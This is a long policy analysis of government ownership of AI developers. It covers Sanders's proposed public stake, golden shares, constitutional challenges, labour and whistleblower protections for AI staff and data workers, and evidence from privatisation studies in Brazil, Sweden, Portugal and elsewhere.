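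The commissioners would have the least to gain personally from protecting the payout. Their pay would not depend on the fund's value, they could not own shares in the companies, and they could not work for any of them for five years after leaving. They would be required to keep the companies solvent but not to maximize their value.

Other officials would be under more pressure, because an industry-wide fall of 10 per cent would take $35 billion a year out of a popular federal programme. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) argues that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. On these figures, that worry is more convincing for rules that affect every developer than for a delay to a single model.

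Ownership could also make politicians more cautious. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah points out that if AI seriously harmed the public, voters might blame a government that owned part of the company and had failed to stop it. He expects the risk of blame to deter politicians from investing. If they did invest, the same risk would give them a reason to support more testing, or to hide bad results.

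The payments might not arrive for years. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value, and as Avi-Yonah notes, AI companies do not typically pay dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the government to receive $350 billion. A politician who had promised voters $1,000 each would have a strong reason to want profits soon, and faster releases are one way to get them.

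The fund could raise cash in other ways. The bill bars payouts that require a sale of shares, but it does not rule out voluntary sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. That seems wrong for a stake of exactly half, because the fund would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions if it sold even one share. They also suggest borrowing against the shares, but lenders might then demand repayment or more security when share prices fell, which would make a slowdown more expensive for the government.

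### Smaller stakes and golden shares

With a passive stake, the government could profit from an early release but could not use its shares to delay a release. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the voluntary deals that Trump and Sam Altman favour to give the government passive stakes.

In their original article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed something between a passive stake and Sanders's half. AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, but the government would not receive a controlling interest. The law could specify which rights the shares carried, such as votes, board seats or a claim on profits. They left the percentage to politicians, who would have to weigh more public influence and more money for injured workers and creators against the risk of driving away private investment.

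A public fund with two seats on a board of ten could see a model's safety test results and argue for delaying its release, but it would need four other directors to agree to get a majority. Giving the shares directly to the public would probably sacrifice most of this influence, because small shareholders are mostly passive.

Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer at the University of Michigan, thinks the main advantage of public ownership is control rather than revenue, and that these limited rights don't provide it. He wants the government to have a golden share in each leading AI company, like those Britain used to regulate privatised utilities. If the share covered model releases, the government could stop one without the support of any director.

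| Form of stake | Could it delay a release? | Does it profit from growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | No | Yes |
| Minority stake with votes | Only with other directors' support | Yes |
| Sanders's half stake | If the board must approve releases, or private votes are divided | Yes |
| Golden share | Yes, if releases are on the list | Little or not at all |

A golden share therefore gives the government the clearest power over a release and the weakest financial reason to allow it. It also partly solves the problem of writing safety into a contract, because nobody has to define a worrying test result in advance. The list only has to name the decision, and the government can judge the evidence when the time comes.

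But if the list covered only public releases, a developer could still use a risky model inside its own laboratory, cut its safety team or shorten its tests. A veto also cannot force a company to start anything, such as a new programme of safety research or higher pay for data workers, whereas a majority on the board could. Avi-Yonah himself suggests that AI may need stronger measures, such as the close supervision that American governments once applied to public utilities.

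### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

Every power in Sanders's bill depends on who controls the seven commissioners. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a clause with the same wording in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three that he could dismiss them, because officials who exercise the president's executive power must answer to the president.

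This rule might not apply to Sanders's commission if voting shares is not an exercise of executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the powers that the Court treated as executive: making rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them in the government's name. A commission that only voted shares and chose directors would do none of these, and in that respect would resemble a public pension fund. But Congress would be giving it public goals to pursue inside private companies, which looks much like carrying out a law.

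Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the commission as modelled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the day of the Slaughter ruling, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority did so because it saw the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. A new commission would not have that history, even if it copied the Federal Reserve's design.

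The early banks are a precedent only for a government shareholder with little power. The federal government owned part of the First Bank, but private investors owned most of both banks, and the president could appoint only a fifth of the directors, according to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*. By contrast, the president would appoint every member of Sanders's commission.

A closer match is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the president could have removed all its members from that work, even the chief justice. No court has ruled on a body that votes the government's shares, but the president could probably remove its commissioners at will.

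If so, a president who wanted a model released could dismiss the four commissioners who had voted to delay it. The bill sets no minimum number of members for a decision, so the remaining three could reverse the vote the same day. The president would still need names from the congressional lists and the Senate's consent to replace the four, but might leave their seats vacant for some time.

Congress could make this harder by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority for a vote to pass, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If Sanders's commission needed five votes to act, the four members of the largest party would have to win over another member. That would make it harder for a president to push a release through, but also harder for the commission to order a delay.

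### Would the tax be an unlawful seizure?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that taking half of a company's stock is plainly a seizure, whatever Congress calls it. Otherwise, he argues, the government could take over a house by calling the transfer a tax payable in land-use rights. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court found that requiring a landlord to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box was a taking.

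Somin wrote before the text of the bill came out. The bill would have companies create new shares, so no investor would have to hand over an old one. But someone who owned 10 per cent of a company would still end up with 5 per cent, and a court might see little difference between that and taking half their shares. Somin also regards control as a key part of property. The bill supports this argument because it would install directors who must put public goals ahead of the company's finances.

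Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments may collect taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to replenish oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The case supports non-cash taxes in general, but it is weaker support for one that transfers control, because Maryland gained no say in how the oyster companies ran their businesses.

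Sanders also argues that AI is a public resource because developers trained it on the public's writing and art. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that Norway and Alaska, whose funds he takes as models, built them on oil and minerals that the state already owned or controlled. Somin adds that almost everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, so the argument would justify seizing nearly any property. If developers used creative work illegally, he thinks its owners should sue for damages, which would go to the people harmed rather than to the Treasury.

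Opponents could also call the measure a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected both challenges in their 2025 article, and noted that the scope of the direct-tax rule is far from certain.

If the government lost the argument about property, it would owe the owners the market value of their loss, about $7 trillion if the estimate by Sanders's office is right. Borrowing that sum at 4 per cent would cost $280 billion a year in interest, leaving $70 billion of the bill's planned $350 billion, or about $206 a person.

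A negotiated stake would avoid most of these problems. Somin objects to Trump's use of subsidies and regulatory pressure to acquire shares, but considers it "less obviously unconstitutional". Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such deals are voluntary when the government also controls a company's contracts and approvals. Still, a company with any freedom to refuse is unlikely to accept directors who may vote against its financial interests. The stakes most likely to survive in court would therefore probably give the government the least say over safety.

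## Which labour protections would AI workers gain or lose?

If a government bought a minority stake in an AI developer, the legal rights of the developer's staff would barely change. In the US, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private-sector employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Its definition of an employer excludes the federal government and "any wholly owned Government corporation", but not companies that the government partly owns. An engineer at a developer half owned by Bernie Sanders's proposed fund would therefore keep those rights, but would lose them if the government bought the rest of the company.

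### The rules for each form of ownership

The table gives the default position. Congress could change most of it in the law that set up the new employer.

| Form | Union rights | Right to strike | Workplace safety enforcement | Pay limits | Dismissal | Protection for reporting danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part stake | Private-sector law | Yes | Inspectors can fine the employer | None from ownership alone | At will, unless a contract limits it | State laws such as California's SB 53, and federal laws on particular subjects |
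| Wholly owned corporation | Federal-sector law, unless Congress or the president excludes it | No | Employer runs its own programme; inspectors cannot fine it | Depends on its founding law | Depends on its founding law | Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Federal agency | Federal-sector law, unless Congress or the president excludes it | No | Employer runs its own programme; inspectors cannot fine it | Civil-service scale | Only for cause after a trial period, with less protection in "policy" jobs | Whistleblower Protection Act, except in intelligence agencies |
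| Contractor-run laboratory | Private-sector law | Yes | Inspectors can fine the contractor; the Energy Department enforces its own rules at nuclear sites | Cap on the pay that the government reimburses | At will, unless a contract limits it | Federal contractor law, except in intelligence work |

Federal employees have had their own labour statute since 1978. It requires agencies to bargain with unions over working conditions, but Congress and the president set most federal pay. Federal unions therefore have to lobby for a pay rise, and *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights* (Wagner, 2026) reports that they were doing so after the November elections. Government corporations normally come under the same statute, but Congress excluded the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, by name, and put the Postal Service under the private-sector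 labour law in 1970.

Federal law bars anyone who strikes against the government from holding a federal job, and makes the strike a crime. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for striking. AI researchers rarely strike, but they have threatened to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and Altman returned within days. Government researchers could still resign individually, but a court might treat a mass resignation as an illegal strike.

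It is unclear whether losing this power would make AI more dangerous. OpenAI's staff used it against a board whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Private-sector labour law also does little for people who stop work because they think a model endangers the public, since it mainly protects collective action over workers' own pay and conditions. It does not cover supervisors, who may include many senior researchers.

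The rules on workplace injury would matter more to people in data centres than to researchers at desks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) explains that the Act covers private employers but not federal, state or local governments. Federal agencies must run their own safety programmes to a consistent standard. Department of Labor inspectors can visit a federal workplace but cannot fine the agency that runs it. They could fine a contractor for exposing its electrician to a dangerous switchboard in a government AI agency's building, but nobody could fine the agency if it employed the electrician directly. A laboratory owned by a state such as California might be better supervised, because a state with an approved safety programme can extend it to public employees.

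Researchers would notice the difference most in their pay. Leading AI researchers can earn many times the top of the general civil-service scale, which is just under $200,000 a year, though special rules allow more for some jobs. A federal agency also cannot offer shares, and conflict-of-interest law could force its staff to sell shares in companies affected by their work. A government corporation would be much freer than an agency to reward researchers who are hard to replace. Congress allows the Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, to match market salaries, and its chief executive earns several million dollars a year. At a contractor-run laboratory, the government reimburses salaries only up to roughly $700,000, with possible exceptions for scientists and engineers, but the contractor can pay more from its own money.

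Agency staff would gain job security in return for lower pay. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A federal agency must normally show cause to dismiss an employee who has completed a trial period, and the employee can appeal. The Trump administration has been weakening this protection. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* reports that the president signed an order in June 2026 removing job protections from certain federal employees. A manager who wrote the rules for releasing models could plausibly count as a "policy" employee. Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026) reports that a full federal appeals court agreed the same month to hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration had based on the president's constitutional powers.

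### How Executive Order 14251 removed bargaining rights

Federal employees' right to bargain also depends partly on the president. The 1978 law lets him exclude an agency if he determines that intelligence, investigative or national security work is "a primary function" of the agency and that applying the law there would be inconsistent with national security. Every president since then except Joe Biden has used this power, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). But a district judge noted, in an opinion published by FindLaw, that no president before 2025 had excluded a whole cabinet department.

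Executive Order 14251, which Trump signed on 27 March 2025, excluded the departments of State, Justice and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and nearly all of the departments of Energy, Defense and the Treasury. It did not apply to most police officers, security guards and firefighters. A second order in August added NASA, the National Weather Service and about half the staff of the patent office. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Union Busting Tests Limits of ‘National Security’ Powers* (2025) estimated that the orders affected more than a million workers, in agencies that employed two-thirds of the federal workforce.

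The White House defended the first order in a fact sheet about defence, borders and energy security. It also complained there that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda", and said Trump supported "constructive partnerships with unions who work with him". The government's personnel office told agencies that union contracts made it harder to dismiss poor performers, bring staff back to the office and carry out mass lay-offs. These complaints are common among employers. The unions argued that national security was a pretext.

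Two district judges blocked the order in spring and early summer 2025. Judge Paul Friedman in Washington thought the president had read "primary function" and "national security work" too broadly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*. Judge James Donato in California found serious evidence that Trump was punishing the unions for criticising and suing his administration.

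Appeals courts soon suspended both rulings, relying partly on the personnel office's instruction that agencies should not cancel union contracts while the cases continued. But agencies began to withdraw from contracts later in 2025, and on 12 February 2026 the personnel office told them to go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026). By mid-March the administration had cancelled contracts for certain workers at the tax service, a bank regulator and the Department of Energy, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On* (2026) reported.

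The Ninth Circuit threw out Donato's injunction on 26 February 2026 and issued an amended opinion on 17 June. It accepted that the unions could bring their case in an ordinary court, but held that Trump would have issued the order for security reasons even if he had also wanted to punish the unions. It did not rule on Friedman's objection that the order went beyond the 1978 law. One of the judges, John Owens, warned that the final outcome could differ once the courts had a full factual record.

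The appeals court in Washington heard three related cases in December 2025. Bloomberg Government thought the court seemed to favour the administration's argument that the unions should first go to the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which settles disputes between federal employers and unions. But the Authority had suspended cases involving the excluded workers. Several unions asked it for a rule that would give them either temporary relief or a decision they could challenge in court. The Authority's *Decision on Petition for Amendment of Rules* (2026) rejected the request on 30 June, partly because the courts were still considering the orders. Wagner's *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs* (2026) reports that in September the National Treasury Employees Union argued that another Authority decision confirmed it could get no remedy there.

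In March 2026 injunctions still protected the bargaining rights of some workers, including teachers at schools for military families and members of several other unions. But favourable rulings did not always help in practice. In a letter published by Senator Collins's office (2026), lawmakers complained that the Authority had refused to process a charge by workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard even though courts had nullified parts of the order. In July unions sued the Pentagon, alleging that it had taken bargaining rights even from workers whom Trump's orders exempted (Wagner, 2026, *Unions sue to restore DOD collective bargaining rights, asserting ‘chaos’*). The next month a judge made the Department of Veterans Affairs keep its contracts with its largest union, but an appeals panel found in October that the judge had improperly examined whether the department was complying with particular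 clauses (Wagner, 2026, *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration*).

In November 2026 the unions were still asking Congress to restore the lost rights. *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted in 2025, as part of a defence bill, to halt the first order, but that the Senate removed the provision. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to repeal the orders by law.

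### Would a state-owned AI developer lose the same rights?

A wholly state-owned AI developer would very probably fall under the exclusion while Trump was president, and might well under his successors. The administration argued in court that any agency that improves the nation's welfare could count as contributing to national security. It excluded half the patent office even though, according to the patent examiners' union, only 26 of the office's more than 14,000 employees check patents for security concerns. An AI developer is much more closely connected to national security, as the government's order restricting Anthropic's models showed.

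Courts could read "national security" more narrowly. In a 1956 case about another federal employment law, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the term to activities directly concerned with protecting the country from subversion or foreign aggression. A laboratory that supplied the armed forces, or tested whether its models could help someone attack a power grid, might meet even that definition. Staff would have a better argument at a laboratory that mostly sold writing and coding tools to businesses, because national security might not be a primary function there.

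Unions would also have to overcome the courts' presumption that the president acted properly. An appeals court relied on that presumption in 1989 when it upheld Reagan's order excluding parts of the US Marshals Service, because the unions had no clear evidence to the contrary. In 2025 the unions could point to the White House's own attacks on them. If a president excluded an AI laboratory without attacking its union, the courts would have much less reason to intervene.

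The laboratory's legal form might affect its workers' bargaining rights more than the work they do. An earlier president excluded the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for Los Alamos, from federal-sector bargaining. But most people at Los Alamos work for the contractor, so the president's power to exclude does not extend to them. They can have a union even though the officials who supervise their employer cannot. Congress could also put a government AI corporation under private-sector labour law, as it did with the Postal Service. That law has no clause allowing the president to exclude an employer.

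Few AI researchers belong to a union now, so the exclusion would mainly prevent them from forming one with enforceable bargaining rights. It would not by itself remove their civil-service protection against dismissal.

### State companies under ordinary labour law

In other countries, union rights depend less on who owns the employer. The German government owns all of Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, but most of the railway's staff work under ordinary labour law, and its train drivers went on strike repeatedly in 2023 and 2024. German law also lets employees choose half the members of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side can usually win a tied vote. Workers at an AI developer organised this way would have a say in choosing its managers, which Sanders's bill would not give them.

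Germany distinguishes between employees and career civil servants, who may not strike. Deutsche Bahn still has some civil servants from before it became a company in 1994. A German AI laboratory set up as a government office could therefore have stricter rules on strikes than one set up as a company, but state ownership alone would not impose them.

Britain also applies ordinary employment law to the staff of state-owned companies, including train operators that the government has taken back from private firms. But in 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned unions at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, on national security grounds. Britain's highest court upheld the ban, and the agency dismissed workers who refused to give up their union membership. A new Labour government ended the ban in 1997. Ordinary labour law might protect workers at a state AI company that served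 the public, but a government could still restrict union rights at a laboratory that did secret work.

### Could staff warn the public?

An AI researcher who discovers a danger needs a legal way to report it and protection from retaliation. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so private employees have few constitutional rights against their employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story came out.

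California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives stronger protection only to AI staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or use contracts to silence them. The danger must involve a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

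Suppose a tester gets the ambiguous result about biological weapons from the earlier example. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", and the tester might not be sure enough. The law might not protect an engineer outside the safety team who saw the same result at all. It also doesn't protect public warnings like Jacob Coxon's.

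Federal employees have broader protection as long as the information is not secret. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee does not need to work in a safety job, and the potential disaster does not need to exceed a certain size. The Act can also cover disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, lost his job after telling a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some flights. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because an agency's regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

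Public employees also have some constitutional protection when they speak as citizens about matters of public concern. Courts weigh their interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. But the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties. A government tester who wrote a memo warning against a release would therefore have to rely on the whistleblower statute. The First Amendment probably would not bind a company that the government only partly owned. The Court has applied it to Amtrak, the passenger railway, but Congress created Amtrak by a special law and the government permanently controlled its board, neither of which is true of OpenAI.

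Secrecy could take away much of the protection that AI workers would gain as federal employees. A government laboratory would probably classify test results showing how a model could help build a weapon or break into military systems. An employee could still take those results to an inspector general or another authorised recipient, but might go to prison for giving them to a journalist. The government could also revoke the employee's security clearance, which is required for classified work. The law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but since 1988 the board that hears federal employees' appeals has had no power to review whether the reasons for a revocation were sound. The president can also exclude an agency from the whistleblower statute if its main work is foreign intelligence.

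Enforcement depends on officials whom the president may control. Bloomberg Government noted that Trump had dismissed the head of the watchdog that investigates federal employees' complaints. In a dispute between an employee and a government AI laboratory, the laboratory and the investigator could answer to the same president.

A separate federal law protects staff at a contractor-run laboratory who report serious public danger connected with the contract. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or their own management, among others, but the law does not protect disclosures to the press and excludes intelligence work. Employees at a partly owned developer would keep whatever state protection they already had. Under full nationalisation, they would probably lose the protection of SB 53, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent.

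Public ownership would thus help researchers with unclassified concerns more than those with classified ones. If the government classified the most dangerous results, the public would be least likely to hear about the riskiest models. Private developers that do secret government work can create the same problem, but nationalisation could extend it to research that a company would have published or discussed more freely.

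### Data workers and their employers

Data workers would gain least from these changes, because most of them do not work directly for the developer. In 2023 TIME reported that Sama, a contractor to OpenAI, paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, at least six times what the workers took home, though some of the difference had to cover Sama's managers, offices and other costs.

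More recent evidence suggests that poor conditions were not confined to that contract. For a 2025 report, the labour rights group Equidem interviewed more than 100 data labellers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. Many described psychological harm, low pay and insecure work. In the United States, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Neither project used a random sample, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part, so the results do not measure average conditions in the industry.

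Developers can also easily cut or stop their orders for this work, since they do not have to dismiss anyone themselves. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Data workers whom companies classify as independent contractors have even less protection, because the National Labor Relations Act does not cover them.

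If the US government took over OpenAI and kept an existing contract with a Kenyan supplier, the supplier would still employ the workers, and Kenyan law would still govern their jobs. The Whistleblower Protection Act and US civil-service rules would not apply to them. The government could offer better terms when it next negotiated the contract, but the previous owner could have done that too.

In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue claims against Meta, even though a contractor had employed them. Nationalising a US AI developer might make a similar case harder, because a US government agency could claim immunity from a foreign court. Many countries, however, do not allow that defence in commercial disputes.

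Public ownership would affect more workers in the United States if the developer became a federal agency, because federal purchasing rules would then cover many of its contractors' employees. The Service Contract Act requires many federal contractors to pay service workers at least the local prevailing wage. The Davis–Bacon Act has a similar rule for construction, so electricians building a data centre for a government AI agency might gain more from nationalisation than the researchers who used it. Neither law would usually apply to a private developer's purchases just because the government owned some of its shares.

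Those wage laws do not apply outside the United States. Federal contracts also ban forced labour and human trafficking abroad, which shows that purchasing rules can cover foreign workplaces. But that ban does not guarantee a decent wage, or counselling for someone who spends the day reading about abuse. Paying 10,000 full-time data workers an extra $2 an hour would cost about $40 million a year if suppliers passed on all the money, which is little compared with what the leading developers spend on computing power. A developer could afford the raise under public or private ownership, but workers would receive it only if the contract required the supplier to pay them and someone checked that it did.

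## What happened to workers elsewhere when ownership changed?

A new owner can change workers' pay even if their legal rights stay the same. In Brazil, state-owned enterprises and private companies hired full-time staff under the same standard contract. Yet when the government sold many of its companies in the 1990s, their workers' pay fell about 25 per cent relative to that of similar workers elsewhere (Arnold, 2022, *The Impact of Privatization of State-Owned Enterprises on Workers*).

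Economists have studied privatisation much more than nationalisation. Using most of the evidence to predict how a state takeover would affect an AI developer's staff therefore requires assuming that nationalisation has the opposite effects to privatisation.

### Pay and jobs in Brazil

Arnold used Brazilian government records of formal jobs, which let him follow workers from one employer to the next. The companies sold between 1996 and 2000 employed about 900,000 people, mostly in telecommunications, electricity and banking. He matched each worker to someone of a similar age, in the same occupation and industry, whose employer had not been sold. Pay in the two groups had moved together before the sales, so the later gap probably came from privatisation. Brazil had cut its tariffs a few years earlier, but the results barely changed when he matched workers in regions that the cuts had affected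 equally.

The losses built up slowly. Arnold (2020), an earlier draft with slightly different totals, put the average loss at 5.6 per cent over roughly the first four years and about 26 per cent after ten. Even people who kept their jobs lost 16 per cent. The new owners of banks cut jobs by about 60 per cent but reduced the pay of those who stayed by only 4 per cent. In telecommunications, pay fell by 17 per cent for staff who stayed, while the job cuts were too small to distinguish from chance.

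Workers with the least education lost the most. Before the sales, state companies paid people without a high-school diploma about 49 per cent more than private employers did, after allowing for differences between workers. Graduates earned about the same in either sector. Ten years after privatisation, workers without a diploma had lost 39 per cent and graduates 16 per cent.

Privatisation also lowered pay at companies that had always been private. Arnold estimated that it reduced average pay across the formal sector by 3 per cent, and that about two-thirds of the fall came from these companies. An electrician who could no longer get a well-paid job at the state power company had less bargaining power with other employers.

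### A formula for the state's effect on pay

Arnold's model of bargaining helps to explain why ownership can raise pay in one place and lower it in another. In slightly simplified notation, a worker's wage is

w = v + γ(r + τ − v)

In this model, v is what a worker could expect from looking for a job elsewhere, r is the company's revenue per worker, and τ is whatever extra the state provides for each job, such as a subsidy or the political value of keeping people employed. The workers' bargaining power, γ, is between 0 and 1. Workers get what they could earn elsewhere plus a share of whatever is left over.

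Suppose v is $40,000, r is $60,000, τ is $10,000 and γ is 0.5. The wage is then $55,000. A private buyer gets no political benefit from jobs, so τ falls to zero, and it bargains harder, so γ falls to 0.25. The wage drops to $45,000. If the buyer also raises revenue per worker to $80,000, the wage is $50,000, and if revenue per worker reaches $100,000, the wage returns to $55,000. Whether privatisation hurts workers depends on how much they gained from state ownership and how much more productive the company becomes.

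### Why workers in other countries lost less

Swedish workers lost less from privatisation than Brazilian workers did, and for a shorter time. *What Is the Cost of Privatization for Workers?* (Olsson and Tåg, 2025) found that privatisation reduced workers' incomes and increased unemployment, but that the social safety net covered half of the losses. The productivity gains were two to six times the workers' losses, and productivity improved when the company replaced its chief executive.

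Olsson and Tåg (2021) compares 52,930 people at 369 companies that were privatised between 1997 and 2011 with workers in the same industries at companies that the state kept. It is an earlier draft, so its estimates may differ from the final ones. Wage income at the privatised companies' workers was 3.7 per cent lower in the first two years and 9 per cent lower in the next two, but recovered by the eighth year. Their risk of unemployment stayed nearly a fifth higher. People without degrees, older workers and recent hires did worst.

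The estimate of lost pay is less certain than the estimate of unemployment. Arnold cites a 2018 version of the Swedish study that found more unemployment but no significant effect on earnings. Swedish workers still plausibly suffered less than Brazilian workers, since SNS (2023), a Swedish research centre, reports that losing a job reduces income less in Sweden than in many other rich countries.

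*The effect of private versus public ownership on labour earnings* (Bastos, Monteiro and Straume, 2011) found that privatisation in Portugal raised wages by about 5 to 7 per cent, with larger gains for highly educated workers. The paper used records from 1991 to 2007 to compare wages before and after each change of ownership, and allowed for fixed differences between workers and between companies.

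Portuguese unions negotiated minimum wages for whole industries, and companies could pay more. Bastos and colleagues found that privatised companies paid further above these minimums. In their model, private owners make more profit to share, and staff work harder because their jobs are less secure. If that is right, some of the extra pay compensated for lost security, though they assumed that loss rather than measuring it. The minimums also limited how far a new owner could cut wages. In Brazil, unions at the telephone company Telebrás tried and failed to get guarantees on pay and jobs written into its sale.

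The largest study covers about 30,000 manufacturing companies in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2008), in *Employment and Wage Effects of Privatization*, compared privatised companies with state-owned ones in the same industry and allowed for each company's existing growth trend. Selling a company to domestic buyers had almost no effect on employment but lowered wages by 2 to 7 per cent. Selling to foreign buyers usually raised both employment and wages.

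| Country | Comparison group | Pay after privatisation | Jobs after privatisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Similar workers at employers that were not sold | About 25% lower | Workplaces about 22% smaller |
| Sweden | Similar workers at companies the state kept | Up to 9% lower, then recovered | Unemployment risk nearly a fifth higher |
| Portugal | Workers whose employer's ownership did not change | 5–7% higher | Not estimated |
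| Hungary, Romania, Russia, Ukraine | Companies still in state hands | 2–7% lower with domestic buyers, usually higher with foreign ones | Little change with domestic buyers, usually more with foreign ones |

Employment held up in Hungary and Romania because the companies grew. Brown, Earle and Telegdy found in *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?* (2005) that privatisation raised productivity by about 28 per cent in Romania and 22 per cent in Hungary, but only 3 per cent in Ukraine. A company that produces 22 per cent more per worker needs fewer workers for the same output, but it can keep them all if it sells 22 per cent more.

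State ownership did not always make jobs more secure. In Ukraine, state companies laid off workers at a higher rate than privatised ones between 1991 and 2002, according to a study cited in Earle's review for IZA World of Labor, *Impact of privatization on employment and earnings*.

The findings differ between countries partly because of what the researchers could measure. Brown and colleagues had averages for each company, not records of individual workers. Those averages stay the same if a company dismisses 20 people and hires 20 others at the same pay. This seems to have happened in Sweden, where the 2021 draft found no change in average pay or total employment at the privatised companies, even though their original staff lost income. The reassuring results from eastern Europe may therefore miss similar losses.

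These studies cover pay and employment, not labour standards as a whole. Earle notes that there is little evidence on fringe benefits or other working conditions.

### Injuries and deaths at work

People often cite Chinese coal mines as evidence that state ownership protects workers. More than 6,000 Chinese coal miners died in 2003, according to the record of a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing. The government had some control over safety in the large state mines but virtually none in the small private mines, where most fatal accidents happened.

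The comparison exaggerates the effect of ownership because the small mines also had less machinery and less training, and many were illegal. China usually reports deaths per tonne of coal, which makes mechanised mines look safer. A mine that produces five times as much coal per worker will have a fifth as many deaths per tonne even if each worker faces the same danger. Owners of small mines may also have had little reason to invest in safety. Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry* attributes many accidents to the lack of legal protection for private investment, since an owner who may lose a mine at any time will hesitate to buy equipment that takes years to pay off. It also says that mine owners routinely falsified death counts to avoid fines and closures, so the true gap could be wider than the official one.

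Shanxi province later took over many small private mines, a rare case of nationalisation. But state ownership did not guarantee good equipment. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group, reported the following year that a third of the safety equipment at China's main state-owned mines was obsolete. It also reported that migrants, about half of the country's coal miners, lacked proper training and usually earned piece rates, which reward speed. Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell steeply over the next decade, but the government was also closing small mines and tightening inspections, so the fall cannot be attributed to the takeovers alone.

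Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, provide better evidence on how closeness to government affects safety. They studied listed Chinese companies in mining, metals, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been at least a vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or an official of similar rank in provincial or central government. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. Among 10,000 workers, that is roughly one death every 14 months instead of one every four years.

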